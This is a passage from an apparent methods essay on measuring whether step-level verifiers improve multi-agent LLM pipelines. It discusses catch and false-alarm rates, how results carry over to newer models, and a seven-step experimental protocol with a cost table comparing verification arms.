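Suppose a verifier catches 80% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones. If the agent is right 60% of the time, 87% of the outputs the verifier accepts are right. If the agent is right 30% of the time, the figure is 66%. In programming benchmarks, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so the same verifier can catch a smaller share of a weaker agent's errors. An experiment should therefore compare methods at two or three budgets and record how often each verifier accepts wrong work.

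The cost of building the system also matters. Training a scorer can take millions of agent calls, and choosing prompts and thresholds takes more. These costs are easiest to judge when reported separately, because how much they add per question depends on how many questions the system will eventually answer.

### Whether a result will hold for newer models

The break-even condition is harder to meet with a more accurate agent, so a check that helps one model may be useless or harmful with its successor. The broadest multi-agent test, by Venkataramani and colleagues, used GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, and most of the agents in *MASPRM* had only 1.5 billion parameters.

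Even models in use at the same time can differ widely in how much errors affect them. Tao and Yin tested three models, each in the same three agent frameworks, on 34 numerical questions. False tool results lowered average accuracy by 50 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 33 for Qwen3.6-35B and 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A perfect check would therefore have appeared more than twice as valuable with GPT-5.4-mini as with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

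Reporting the share of failures that a check removes makes results easier to compare. A gain of five points removes 17% of failures when the agent's success rate starts at 70%, but half of them when it starts at 90%. This measure doesn't predict results for a new model, because the errors that remain may be of a different kind. Repeating the main comparison whenever the model changes is the only reliable way to find out.

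### A protocol

The following plan tests step checking in a four-agent pipeline like the one in the district example. The verifier chooses among three candidates at each step. The plan also works for other tasks with checkable answers.

1. Write down the main comparison before running anything. Here it is whether the verifier gets more questions right by choosing at each step than by choosing among full runs, at the same cost and on the same questions.

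2. Collect about 900 questions. Newly published statistical tables are a good source, because the models can't have seen them in training. Two people should check every answer independently. Keep 200 questions for tuning and 700 for the test, which leaves a margin over the 620 needed to detect a gain of five points. Assign related questions, such as those based on the same table, to the same group.

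3. Use the tuning questions to choose the prompts and decide what the verifier reads. Measure the cost of each arm and how often the two main arms disagree. If they disagree on more than 20% of questions, the test will need more than 620. If the single run is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, find different questions. Then fix every setting.

4. Run all the arms on all 700 test questions, in random order and over the same days, in case the provider changes the model or the websites change. The table assumes that a verifier call costs as much as an agent call. The measured costs from the tuning stage should replace this assumption.

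| Arm | Procedure | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | One run | 4 |
| Majority vote | Four runs | 16 |
| Same verifier on full runs | Three runs on a quarter of questions, four on the rest, with one verifier call each | 16 on average |
| Random choice of steps | Three candidates at each step | 12 |
| Second attempt | Two runs, keeping the second | 8 |
| Step checking | Three candidates and one verifier call at each step | 16 |

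The random-choice and second-attempt arms are controls. They use fewer calls because more unchecked attempts wouldn't improve their expected results. A test of repairs would need a different control, in which the agents redo as many steps as in the checked system but receive no findings. The experiment takes 72 calls per question, or about 50,000 in total.

5. Score every answer with a program. Then have two people score the same 40 questions from each arm without knowing which arm produced the answers. If the program makes more mistakes on one arm than on another, correct it and rescore all the arms.

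6. Calculate the difference between the two main arms question by question, with a 95% interval that resamples whole groups of related questions. Report the number of questions that only one of the two arms got right, the full cost and time per question, and the pass@k of the full runs. Also have people label a sample of steps, so that the verifier's catch rate and false alarm rate are available to explain the result.

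7. Repeat the two main arms with a second model of clearly different ability, and at half and double the budget.

If step checking beats the same verifier applied to full runs, the timing of the check matters. If the two perform equally well and both beat the majority vote, the verifier helps but can run at the end, where it is usually simpler to add. If the majority vote does as well as either, the pipeline needs no verifier for these questions. An interval from −2 to +6 points would leave open whether step checking helps, and one could then use the measured rate of disagreement to estimate how many more test questions are needed.
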